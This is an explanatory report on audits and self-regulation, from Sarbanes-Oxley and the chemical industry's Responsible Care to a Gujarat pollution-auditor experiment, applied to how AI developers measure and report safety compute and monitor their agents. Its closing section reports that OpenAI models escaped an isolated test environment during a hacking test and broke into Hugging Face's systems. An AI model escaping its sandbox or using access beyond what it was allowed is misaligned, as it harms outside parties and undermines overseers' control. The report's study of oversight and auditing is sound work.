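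Avoidance is less likely to explain Iliev's finding on earnings, because companies that reported lower earnings to stay below the threshold would make the exempt group look more conservative, which would hide some of the law's effect. Researchers can also reduce the problem by grouping companies by the float they had before they knew about the rule, or by checking whether unusually many companies are just below the threshold.

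An audit law for AI developers could set a similar threshold, based on revenue or computing power, but too few frontier developers would be close to it for such a study.

### What the audits cost

Audit fees are the easiest cost of section 404 to measure. Among companies first required to have their controls audited in 2006, the control audit made up a median of 42% of total audit fees. At that share, a company that paid its auditor $1 million would have spent $420,000 on the control audit, which would have raised its bill by 72% from $580,000. These companies had recently grown past the threshold, so the figure is a guide to small companies rather than large ones.

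Complying with section 404 cost more than most people had expected, and regulators tried to reduce the cost in 2007. A new rule, Auditing Standard No. 5, required auditors to concentrate on the areas where a serious error was most likely and to adapt the audit to the size of the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, also published guidance for management.

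Among companies that had their first control audit in 2007, the audit accounted for a median of 37% of total fees, compared with 42% a year earlier. At those shares, a company paying the same $580,000 for other audit work would have paid about $340,000 for the control audit instead of $420,000. The change was not statistically significant, though, and the two figures come from different groups of companies. The share could also have fallen because other audit work became more expensive. The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest saving or with none.

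The SEC then surveyed companies online about their total costs. Participation was voluntary and open to all companies with experience of section 404 (SEC 2008). Financial executives responded in December 2008 and January 2009, according to the SEC's analysis. Executives annoyed by the costs may have been more likely to respond, and they had some reason to give high estimates while the SEC was considering further changes.

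Larger companies paid more in total, but smaller ones paid more relative to their assets. Some of the work, such as learning the rules and documenting how the accounts are prepared, is the same at any company. For example, if compliance costs $500,000 at a company with $100 million in assets and $3 million at one with $3 billion, the smaller company pays 0.5% of its assets and the larger one 0.1%.

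Most of the cost of compliance came from work inside the companies, so audit fees were less than half of the total. In the example above, a control audit of $420,000 would imply a total cost of more than $840,000. Similarly, external audits and certification made up only a tenth of the cost of setting up the Polish safety systems.

Even total spending on section 404 is a poor measure of how much controls improve, because much of the work done by the company's own employees is also checking. They document controls and test whether colleagues follow them. Controls improve when someone fixes the problems that the checks find, for example by changing the accounting software so that nobody can approve their own payments.

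### Whether financial reporting improved

Iliev's finding on conservative earnings is the best evidence here that reporting changed. A company with conservative accounts records likely losses early and waits longer to count uncertain profits. If a customer who owes $1 million is in financial trouble, the company writes off the debt now instead of hoping for payment next year. Scandals such as Enron's involved inflated profits, so more caution was a reasonable aim for the law.

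Cautious accounting is not always accurate, though. A company that writes off too much of what a customer owes this year will report extra profit next year when the customer pays after all, so both years' earnings will be wrong. Fewer corrections to published accounts would be better evidence of improvement, provided that auditors were looking just as hard for mistakes.

The law also seems to have made some accounts less accurate. The companies that reported lower earnings to stay below the threshold were distorting the same figures that section 404 was supposed to make more reliable. A study of only the companies that complied would miss this effect.

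The fall in market value means that investors expected compliance to cost small companies more than it would earn them. The law may still have been worthwhile, because a company's share price leaves out most of the benefits to other people. Banks that lend to the company gain from reliable accounts, and shareholders of other companies may gain too if fewer scandals increase trust in the market.

Section 404 had the opposite effect on share prices to the one found in the study of 111 ISO/IEC 27001 announcements. The difference may reflect which companies were audited more than the quality of either audit. Companies usually seek a certificate when they expect it to pay off, whereas section 404 also applied to companies that expected to lose money on it. If a government made ISO/IEC 27001 compulsory, the average effect on share prices might turn negative, but the effect on security spending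 could be larger, because the rule would also reach companies that had been avoiding the work.

Such companies and their investors also have reason to oppose the rule. Critics of section 404(b) warned that its cost would drive small companies off the stock exchange or deter them from joining it, as Agulnik explains in *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404’s Effect on Financial Reporting Quality*. The SEC repeatedly postponed the attestation requirement for small companies, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exempted those below $75 million. Their managers must still assess the companies' controls, but no outside auditor has to attest to their assessment.

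## Chemical plants and pollution auditors: what happens when checks are weak or strong

For more than a decade, the US chemical industry let companies assess themselves under its main safety programme, Responsible Care, much as small listed companies now assess their own financial controls. It later required outside audits, so researchers can compare members' results before and after the change. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors who measure factories' pollution.

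### Responsible Care's early years

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite US polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near the plants, the public did not distinguish between companies, so one careless firm could bring stricter regulation for all of them. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

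The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and customers' safe use of products. Like a management-system standard, they specified what companies had to organise but set no target for results. The pollution code required ongoing reductions in waste and releases but did not specify their size. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

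Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Supporters expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies would learn from each other at the association's many meetings. Sceptics expected some companies to join for the reputation without doing the work. If outsiders could not tell these companies from the rest, membership would protect them from criticism.

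### Whether members cut pollution

King and Lenox tested these predictions with emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of a very dangerous one could count as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and industry:

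$$RE_{it} = E_{it} - (\alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}s_{it}^2)$$

Here *E* is the weighted emissions of facility *i* in year *t*, and *s* is its size, estimated from the number of employees. The part in brackets is the prediction for industry *j* in that year. A facility with a positive standardised *RE* is dirtier than others of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. Selection ran the other way in the Basque data, where the better performers sought certificates. The pattern fits the sceptics' view that polluters joined because they had the most to gain from a good name, but companies with the most to learn also had reason to join.

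Members then improved more slowly relative to their industries, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. The difference was statistically significant in the main model but not in one that controlled for permanent differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up members' improvement than that the programme slowed it.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and by only about 2 at members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted the attention of campaigners and others to companies that had not joined. If so, non-members are a poor comparison group, because the programme changed their behaviour too.

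The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, think the study leaves the main question open. They point out that its main model does not correct for selection, while the stricter one relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Some of the production data were also unreliable, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio to the previous year's output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

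Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's own solution relies on the fact that a company joins Responsible Care on behalf of all its plants. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure gives it no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana. They therefore used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict membership, then estimated how membership affected pollution at the plant they were studying. The method fails if companies copy cleaner technology from one plant to another, although statistical tests can detect some such problems.

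In their working paper, which covers 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, members did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar non-members. In several versions of the model, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher. Their final estimate, from a larger sample, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, roughly four times the average yearly fall across all plants. The size of the estimate depends on the model, but neither pair of researchers found that membership reduced pollution.

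### Why accidents may have fallen

The same economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

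This time they predicted membership from the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air rules already required it to reduce. A company already bound by those rules could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. They argue that equipment for cleaning exhaust air does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the rules should not affect accidents directly.

The estimate is probably too large. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* reports that it is significant only at the 10% level and implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme. That is almost four times the actual rate at non-members, which was 1.12. Members' plants may well have been more dangerous, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

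The results for types of accident are also inconsistent. The model predicts that without the programme, every 100 member plants would have had 6.70 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the codes. These are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot exceed the overall rate of 4.31. The direction of the effect may still be right, but the model does not measure its size well.

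When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated that the programme prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants, so this implies a reduction of roughly 30%. This estimate is easier to believe, though matching cannot account for differences that the researchers did not observe.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution by the cost of each improvement. Preventing accidents depends heavily on senior managers paying attention to safety and correcting mistakes. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and face other chief executives at regional meetings may do both, and fewer accidents reduce the company's insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and many of the emissions were legal, so the company might get nothing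 back.

If this explanation is correct, the programme led companies to make improvements that required attention but not those that required money. An AI developer under similar pressure might start holding a safety meeting before each release, which costs little, without giving its evaluators more computing power. None of these studies measured what the companies spent, so the explanation is an inference from the outcomes.

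### After outside certification became compulsory

Quality Digest reports that the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, as the law came to require more of what the programme covered. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and people outside the industry were calling for independent oversight. After intense debate among its members, the association replaced the codes' self-assessments with a management system and required outside auditors to certify it.

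Certification began in 2005. Members had to complete their first audits, at headquarters and a sample of facilities, by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. They could combine the audit with certification to ISO 14001, on which the association modelled the requirement. Auditors looked for a working management system and progress towards the company's goals, but did not hold facilities to an emissions limit.

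In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, with or without a correction for selection.

In a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the percentage decline in emissions after 2005 was not significantly different between members and non-members. A simple comparison in pounds could be mistaken for evidence of success, because the gap between the two groups' average emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per facility. But members emitted more to begin with, so the same percentage decline removes more pounds at their facilities.

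The draft excludes facilities that moved into or out of the programme, so the comparison omits any companies that left because they expected to fail an audit. The draft also shows signs of a larger effect in 2009 and 2010. Certification may therefore have taken several years to work, although one or two favourable years are weak evidence.

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents either. The sample had 10,315 yearly observations from 1,136 facilities. If accidents were as rare as in the earlier study, the sample would include only about 130 of them, so the study could have missed even a useful reduction.

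Certification may also have come too late to have much visible effect, because members had followed the programme for over 15 years and any benefit from management's attention may already have appeared. The results suggest that adding an outside audit to an existing management system is not enough to produce a clear fall in pollution, though they do not show that outside audits are useless. Similarly, the British survey found little sign that certified firms had larger environmental research budgets than firms with uncertified systems.

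### What members say they spend on security

Spending figures exist for one part of Responsible Care, the Security Code, which the association added after the attacks of September 2001. The code requires members to identify threats to their sites and take measures in proportion to the risk. The association's president said in a statement published by Security Magazine that members had invested nearly $3 billion in the code's first five years. The association then represented 133 manufacturers, so the average was about $4.5 million per company per year.

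Whelchel (2019) told the House of Representatives that the total had passed $23 billion. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code* (2024) reports a total of more than $27 billion since September 2001, including over $2 billion in 2023.

These totals are hard to turn into yearly budgets. The total rose by about $4 billion in the four and a half years between the 2019 testimony and the 2024 document. If over $2 billion of that came in 2023, members spent less than $2 billion in the other three and a half years combined, unless rounding has distorted the totals considerably. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety and Security By The Numbers*, from the programme's 38th year, still gives the total as more than $27 billion, although two more years at the 2023 rate would have taken it past $30 billion.

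The American Chemistry Council (2009) also wrote, on a page since archived, that its members invested more than $2 billion a year in safety at their facilities. Safety and security spending overlap, since a fence around a chlorine tank could count as either, and none of these statements defines what members included.

The published totals also don't show what the code changed. Chemical companies would have spent more on guards and fences after the September 2001 attacks even without it, and the association gives no figures for non-members or for members before the attacks. Although the industry has published a large and growing safety total for two decades, outsiders still can't calculate the share spent on safety.

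### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues chose which firms faced a stricter auditor, with the help of Gujarat's pollution regulator. Researchers can seldom do this.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the water and air, and send a report to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed false reports.

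But each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. They could charge less because a factory that wanted a favourable report did not need real measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

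| | Usual audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee (rupees) | About 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

For the re-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant *p*, they calculated:

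$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{re-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of re-check readings}}$$

An auditor who reported 140 units of dust when the re-check found 180 would score −0.5 if the standard deviation was 80. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

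To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also re-checked a sample of factories that had the usual audits, without warning the auditors. Many false reports gave readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

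Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year also reported more truthfully at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others, and the reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an accurate report because, in practice, Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

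Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than any of the comparisons of certified firms. Around 30% of factories submitted no audit in a typical year, but this rate did not differ significantly between the two groups. The final pollution survey also included factories that had not submitted an audit.

The experiment does not show which change mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks together. They argue that each needs the others. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and an auditor who depends on the factory for next year's work has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had its own effect in the second year, but it does not come from a randomized comparison.

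The experiment also does not show the effect on spending. Duflo and colleagues used audit reports, re-checks, a final survey of pollution and the regulator's records, but they do not describe any of these as measuring what factories spent on reducing pollution. Some factories may have bought new filters, while others may have switched on equipment they already owned, which costs money to run but needs no new investment.

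The audits themselves cost about 21,000 rupees more per factory per year, or roughly $400 at the time. That is a small sum for a factory, but it nearly doubled the price of an audit. The complaint to European Accreditation about unpaid preparation hours suggests that certifiers of management systems face similar pressure on price. ISO/IEC 42006's common method for audit time addresses only part of that pressure, because clients still choose and pay the certifier.

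The auditors' independence does not explain the whole difference between Gujarat and Responsible Care. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution itself, and a regulator with severe powers read their reports, whereas Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems, and a company that failed could at worst lose its membership. Paying an AI developer's certifier through a central pool could therefore change little if a bad report had no consequences.

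### When practice follows the certificate

Firms with the same certificate can differ widely in what they do. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that facilities that thoroughly implemented the requirements of ISO 14001 improved their environmental performance more than those that implemented them superficially. An average over all certified firms can therefore hide a real effect at some of them.

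Short and Toffel (2010) studied US facilities that had told regulators they would police themselves, a commitment similar to certification but without a certificate. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of following the law. This complicates the finding from Gujarat, where the threat of penalties seems to have helped. One possible explanation is that companies under threat may make promises they don't intend to keep, while continued monitoring makes those promises harder to break.

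The US nuclear industry had an active trade association backed by a regulator. King and Lenox describe how the association twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

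All this evidence comes from industries whose harm outsiders can at least partly measure. Two people with the same instrument should be able to agree on how much dust a chimney emits. Much of what a management-system auditor examines can't be measured this way, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Gujarat's auditors had instruments under the old system too, but they had little reason to use them properly and report honestly until someone other than the plants paid for the work and checked it.

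Some management work also leaves evidence that a second auditor could check. At an AI developer, the auditor could rerun a sample of the company's safety tests and compare the scores, or check whether staff completed each risk assessment before the model's release. Whether the risk assessment considered the right dangers is a matter of judgement, so if two competent auditors disagreed about it, no measurement could determine which of them should receive the higher fee.

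## What AI developers' safety spending figures measure

Two auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment considered the right dangers, but they should be able to agree on how many chips ran a safety test and for how long. Computing power, usually called compute, is one of the largest costs of developing AI, so developers have good reason to record who uses it. They have published very little about how much of it goes to safety. The main figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources:

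| Figure | Period | What it counts | What it divides by | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Compute for safety work, such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation | Compute for AI research and development | Anthropic |
| About 20% | August 2026 | Extra compute for a new monitoring system | Compute cost of the work it monitors | OpenAI |
| 373 of more than 11,000 | 2026 | People with safety-related jobs | Estimated employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | Glass.ai |
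| 20% | Promised in 2023 | Compute for safety research | OpenAI's compute | OpenAI |

Alignment research is work on making models behave as people intend, and interpretability research is the study of what happens inside them. The two 20% figures measure largely different things, and neither is comparable with Anthropic's 6%.

### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic released its estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. The document covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little help), and how it divides its compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute for AI research went to safety in the sample week. The total excludes compute used to answer customers' questions,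 which may be a large part of all compute at a company with many customers.

Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni writes that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the same account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research took 12% of Anthropic's research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. More outlets support the first version, but the second is also plausible because Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require measuring that share.

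In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary merges the two numbers into a range and says that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. But the total covers only research compute, and the safety work includes more than monitoring. The estimate for safety's share of all research compute is about 6%, whichever version of the 12% is right.

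Soni reports that Anthropic calls its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. The effect depends on how much compute this work used. If it used another 4% of research compute, splitting that evenly would raise the safety share to 8%, and counting it all as safety would raise the share to 10%.

A week is also a short sample for work that comes in bursts. Suppose safety teams use 6 units of compute every week, while other researchers use 74 units in a quiet week and 114 during a large training run. The safety share would be 7.5% in the quiet week and 5% during the training run, although the safety teams used the same amount of compute in both.

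Spending 6% of compute on safety also doesn't mean spending 6% of staff time or money on it. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. For example, a researcher might find a dangerous pattern by reading a model's answers for a month, which uses very little compute.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), claims that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks, informing the public and advocating regulation. The 6% figure does not contradict him, because these efforts include people's time. But he gives no number, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

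The estimate also cannot show a change, because no comparable estimate exists from before Anthropic's certification. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, so the July figure could become a baseline for measuring later changes.

### OpenAI's monitoring cost and its earlier pledge

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). For example, a $100 million training run would cost about $120 million with monitoring. OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the difference.

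How much of OpenAI's total compute this represents depends on how much of its work the system covers. If *c* is the covered work's share of compute before monitoring, the monitoring system's share of the new total is:

$$s = \frac{0.2\,c}{1 + 0.2\,c}$$

If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take about 2% of the total. It would take 9% if the system covered half, and under 17% even if the system covered everything. The riskiest work may be a small part of what OpenAI does, but it may also include some of its largest training runs.

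In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the team used, so the pledge is evidence of what the company intended in 2023, not of what it spent.

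The wording of such promises also matters when a company grows quickly. A developer can promise a share of its current compute or of its future compute. If its compute doubles every year, 20% of the first year's total is 2.5% of the fourth year's.

### Counting people

The staff estimate also comes from the Mint column. The columnist asked Glass.ai to investigate after the developers declined to say how many people worked on safety. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people whose work included aligning models with human values, keeping them secure or protecting users' mental health. It found 373 people at the four developers, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four have more than 11,000 employees, so this is at most 3.4% of their staff.

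The count probably misses people whose profiles are vague or out of date. But Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report security flaws. Many bug bounty participants are outsiders who would not be among the 11,000 employees. So the estimate could be too high in places, although the companies complain only that it is too low.

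Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing AI's risks. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. These three companies objected but did not offer other numbers, and xAI did not respond.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. If ten engineers who train models each spend two days a week making them refuse dangerous requests, they do the work of four full-time safety staff, but their job titles would not show this. But a company could use the same argument to count almost everyone it employs as safety staff. To avoid this problem, it could publish the hours each team spends on safety and how it defines safety work. Even if there were three times as many safety staff as Glass.ai estimates, they would make up about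 10% of the workforce.

Staff counts also miss work that companies have automated. Raj reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which about 50 reach a human. Anthropic could double this monitoring by buying more chips and hiring almost no one. Its compute for safety would then rise while the share of its staff working on safety stayed the same. Similarly, European organisations' cybersecurity spending rose as a share of IT budgets while security's share of IT staff fell.

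The share of a company's research papers that are about safety would be even harder to interpret. A company may keep its most important test results confidential because they describe how to misuse a model, but publish three papers on a less sensitive project.

### What counts as safety work

Both the compute figures and the staff count depend on how safety work is defined. Training a model to follow instructions is hard to classify. Developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, which makes it less likely to do something its user did not ask for. This training also makes the model much more useful, which customers would pay for even if they did not care about safety. It may also make the model better at following a criminal's instructions, unless the developer also trains it to refuse.

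Security work poses a similar problem because it can protect both the public and the company. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make it harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. The clusters protect the public because a thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. They also protect the company's technology from competitors. Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to guard its algorithmic secrets.

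The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Any large software company would fix some of these. A safety figure could include only the spending that exceeds the security budget of a similar company without dangerous models, but someone would have to estimate that budget. British manufacturers faced the same problem when they had to decide how much of an efficient furnace's price was environmental spending.

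Monitoring AI agents sounds more clearly like safety work. According to Raj, every action by Anthropic's internal agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any given time. A monitor might stop an agent from attacking another company's website, but it might also stop one from deleting Anthropic's own data by mistake, a check any business would want.

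Monitoring also increases with the number of agents. A company that doubles its agents from 30,000 to 60,000 and checks each one as before will use about twice as much compute for monitoring, but each agent will be no safer. An analyst who saw only the compute figures could mistake the greater hazard from having more agents for greater caution.

Even the people doing interpretability research may not know whether to classify it as safety spending. Suppose a team finds the part of a model that is active when the model makes up a source. Other researchers could use the discovery to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and product engineers could use it to make the model more accurate. If the company classifies the project at the start, it has to rely on the team's purpose, but if it waits to see the effects, it will have to revise its published figures later.

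Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter rule than Anthropic's. They would count compute as capabilities work if it improved capabilities at all, even if it also improved safety. A project that mainly benefits safety but slightly improves the product would therefore count as capabilities work. Anthropic's treatment of equal contributions suggests that Anthropic would count the same project as safety work. A developer could thus report a lower safety share under Dean and Larsen's rule for the same work.

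### One company, three totals

Even with an agreed definition of safety work, the choice of denominator can determine whether a company seems to be spending more or less on it. The following example uses an invented developer that spends money on compute for safety research:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research compute | $300m | $360m |
| All research compute | $5.0bn | $4.5bn |
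| All compute, including compute for customers | $10bn | $15bn |
| Revenue | $20bn | $24bn |
| Safety as a share of research compute | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Safety as a share of all compute | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Safety as a share of revenue | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The company spent 20% more on safety compute in the second year. Safety's share of research compute rose by a third, but its share of all compute fell by a fifth, so the company could accurately announce an increase and a critic could accurately point to a decrease. The share of research compute is better for judging how much safety research accompanies the development of new models, and the share of all compute is better if the harm comes mainly from how many people use those models.

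How the company classifies monitoring could affect its safety share more than a year of real growth. If in the first year it had also monitored $1 billion of its riskiest research at an overhead of 20%, that would have added $200 million to both safety and research compute and raised the safety share from 6% to 9.6%.

A share can be converted to an absolute amount only if the total is known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for running their models. These totals differ from the compute a developer owns, because some rent most of what they use. Multiplying Anthropic's 6% by Epoch AI's estimate of its research compute would give a rough absolute figure, if both define research the same way.

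### Logging compute by purpose

Dean and Larsen want companies to record what they use compute for and have an outside auditor check the records. They designed the system to verify a slowdown, in which companies would use less of their compute to make AI more capable, but the same records could make safety shares easier to interpret.

In the first step, a company logs every job that runs on its chips, including how long it ran and on what type of chip. For a research job, the log also records the person responsible, the code and data, and any other jobs or agents the job started. For monitoring, it records the work the monitor was checking. Logs like these would let OpenAI convert its 20% overhead into a share of all its compute. A company would keep records of customers' conversations only where its agreements with them allow it.

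The second step is to convert time on different chips to a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours, and to sort the work into capabilities and everything else. AI would do some of the sorting and people the rest. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that many cases are hard to classify, but they argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as companies cannot make large advances in capabilities with compute outside that category.

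In a hypothetical published result, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers, and 4% to filters that check for misuse. Another 2% is customer use that feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. Other research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute. Counting the filters as well would double the share of all compute to 8%. Some of the other research may have nothing to do with safety, such as a study of how AI affects employment, so a company would still need to label safety work separately.

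Companies would publish these results regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects outside the capabilities category. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling about 30 projects, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capabilities category were really capabilities work, the chance that the sample would include none of that work would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be about 55%. The sample would therefore usually include examples of large errors but often miss small ones, and readers would still have to recognise capabilities work from the descriptions.

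A company that chooses its own labels can game them, especially if a high share of capabilities work brings penalties. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor, but this estimate does not come from a trial.

An error of that size may be acceptable for verifying a slowdown. In a second invented example, where companies slow down, all capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and an auditor would notice that drop even if the estimate were off by six percentage points. But the same error could obscure a developer's increase in safety research from 4% of compute to 6%, even though that is a rise of half. The method would therefore be less useful for showing whether a certificate had changed a safety budget.

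A slowdown also doesn't necessarily lead to more safety work. In the second example, serving customers takes 51% of compute, so about two-thirds of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers. IFP, an American think tank, similarly proposes that companies that cross a risk threshold in automated research could move compute and staff to serving customers and developing new applications. This might reduce the danger, but counting that compute as safety spending would be misleading.

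Dean and Larsen also want false figures to have consequences. They suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety framework required by California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures or under stricter regulation. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so it already has investors who could object to misleading financial reports. However, the usual headings in company accounts, such as research and development, do not separate safety from other research, so a safety figure would need its own line and definition.

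### The incidents and spending changes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. Other break-ins during developers' internal tests had gone unnoticed for months.

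On 7 August, OpenAI received strong results from internal tests of Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Constantin names the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra results as the two events that led OpenAI to slow down.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and it was using the new monitoring system for the riskiest work. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down.

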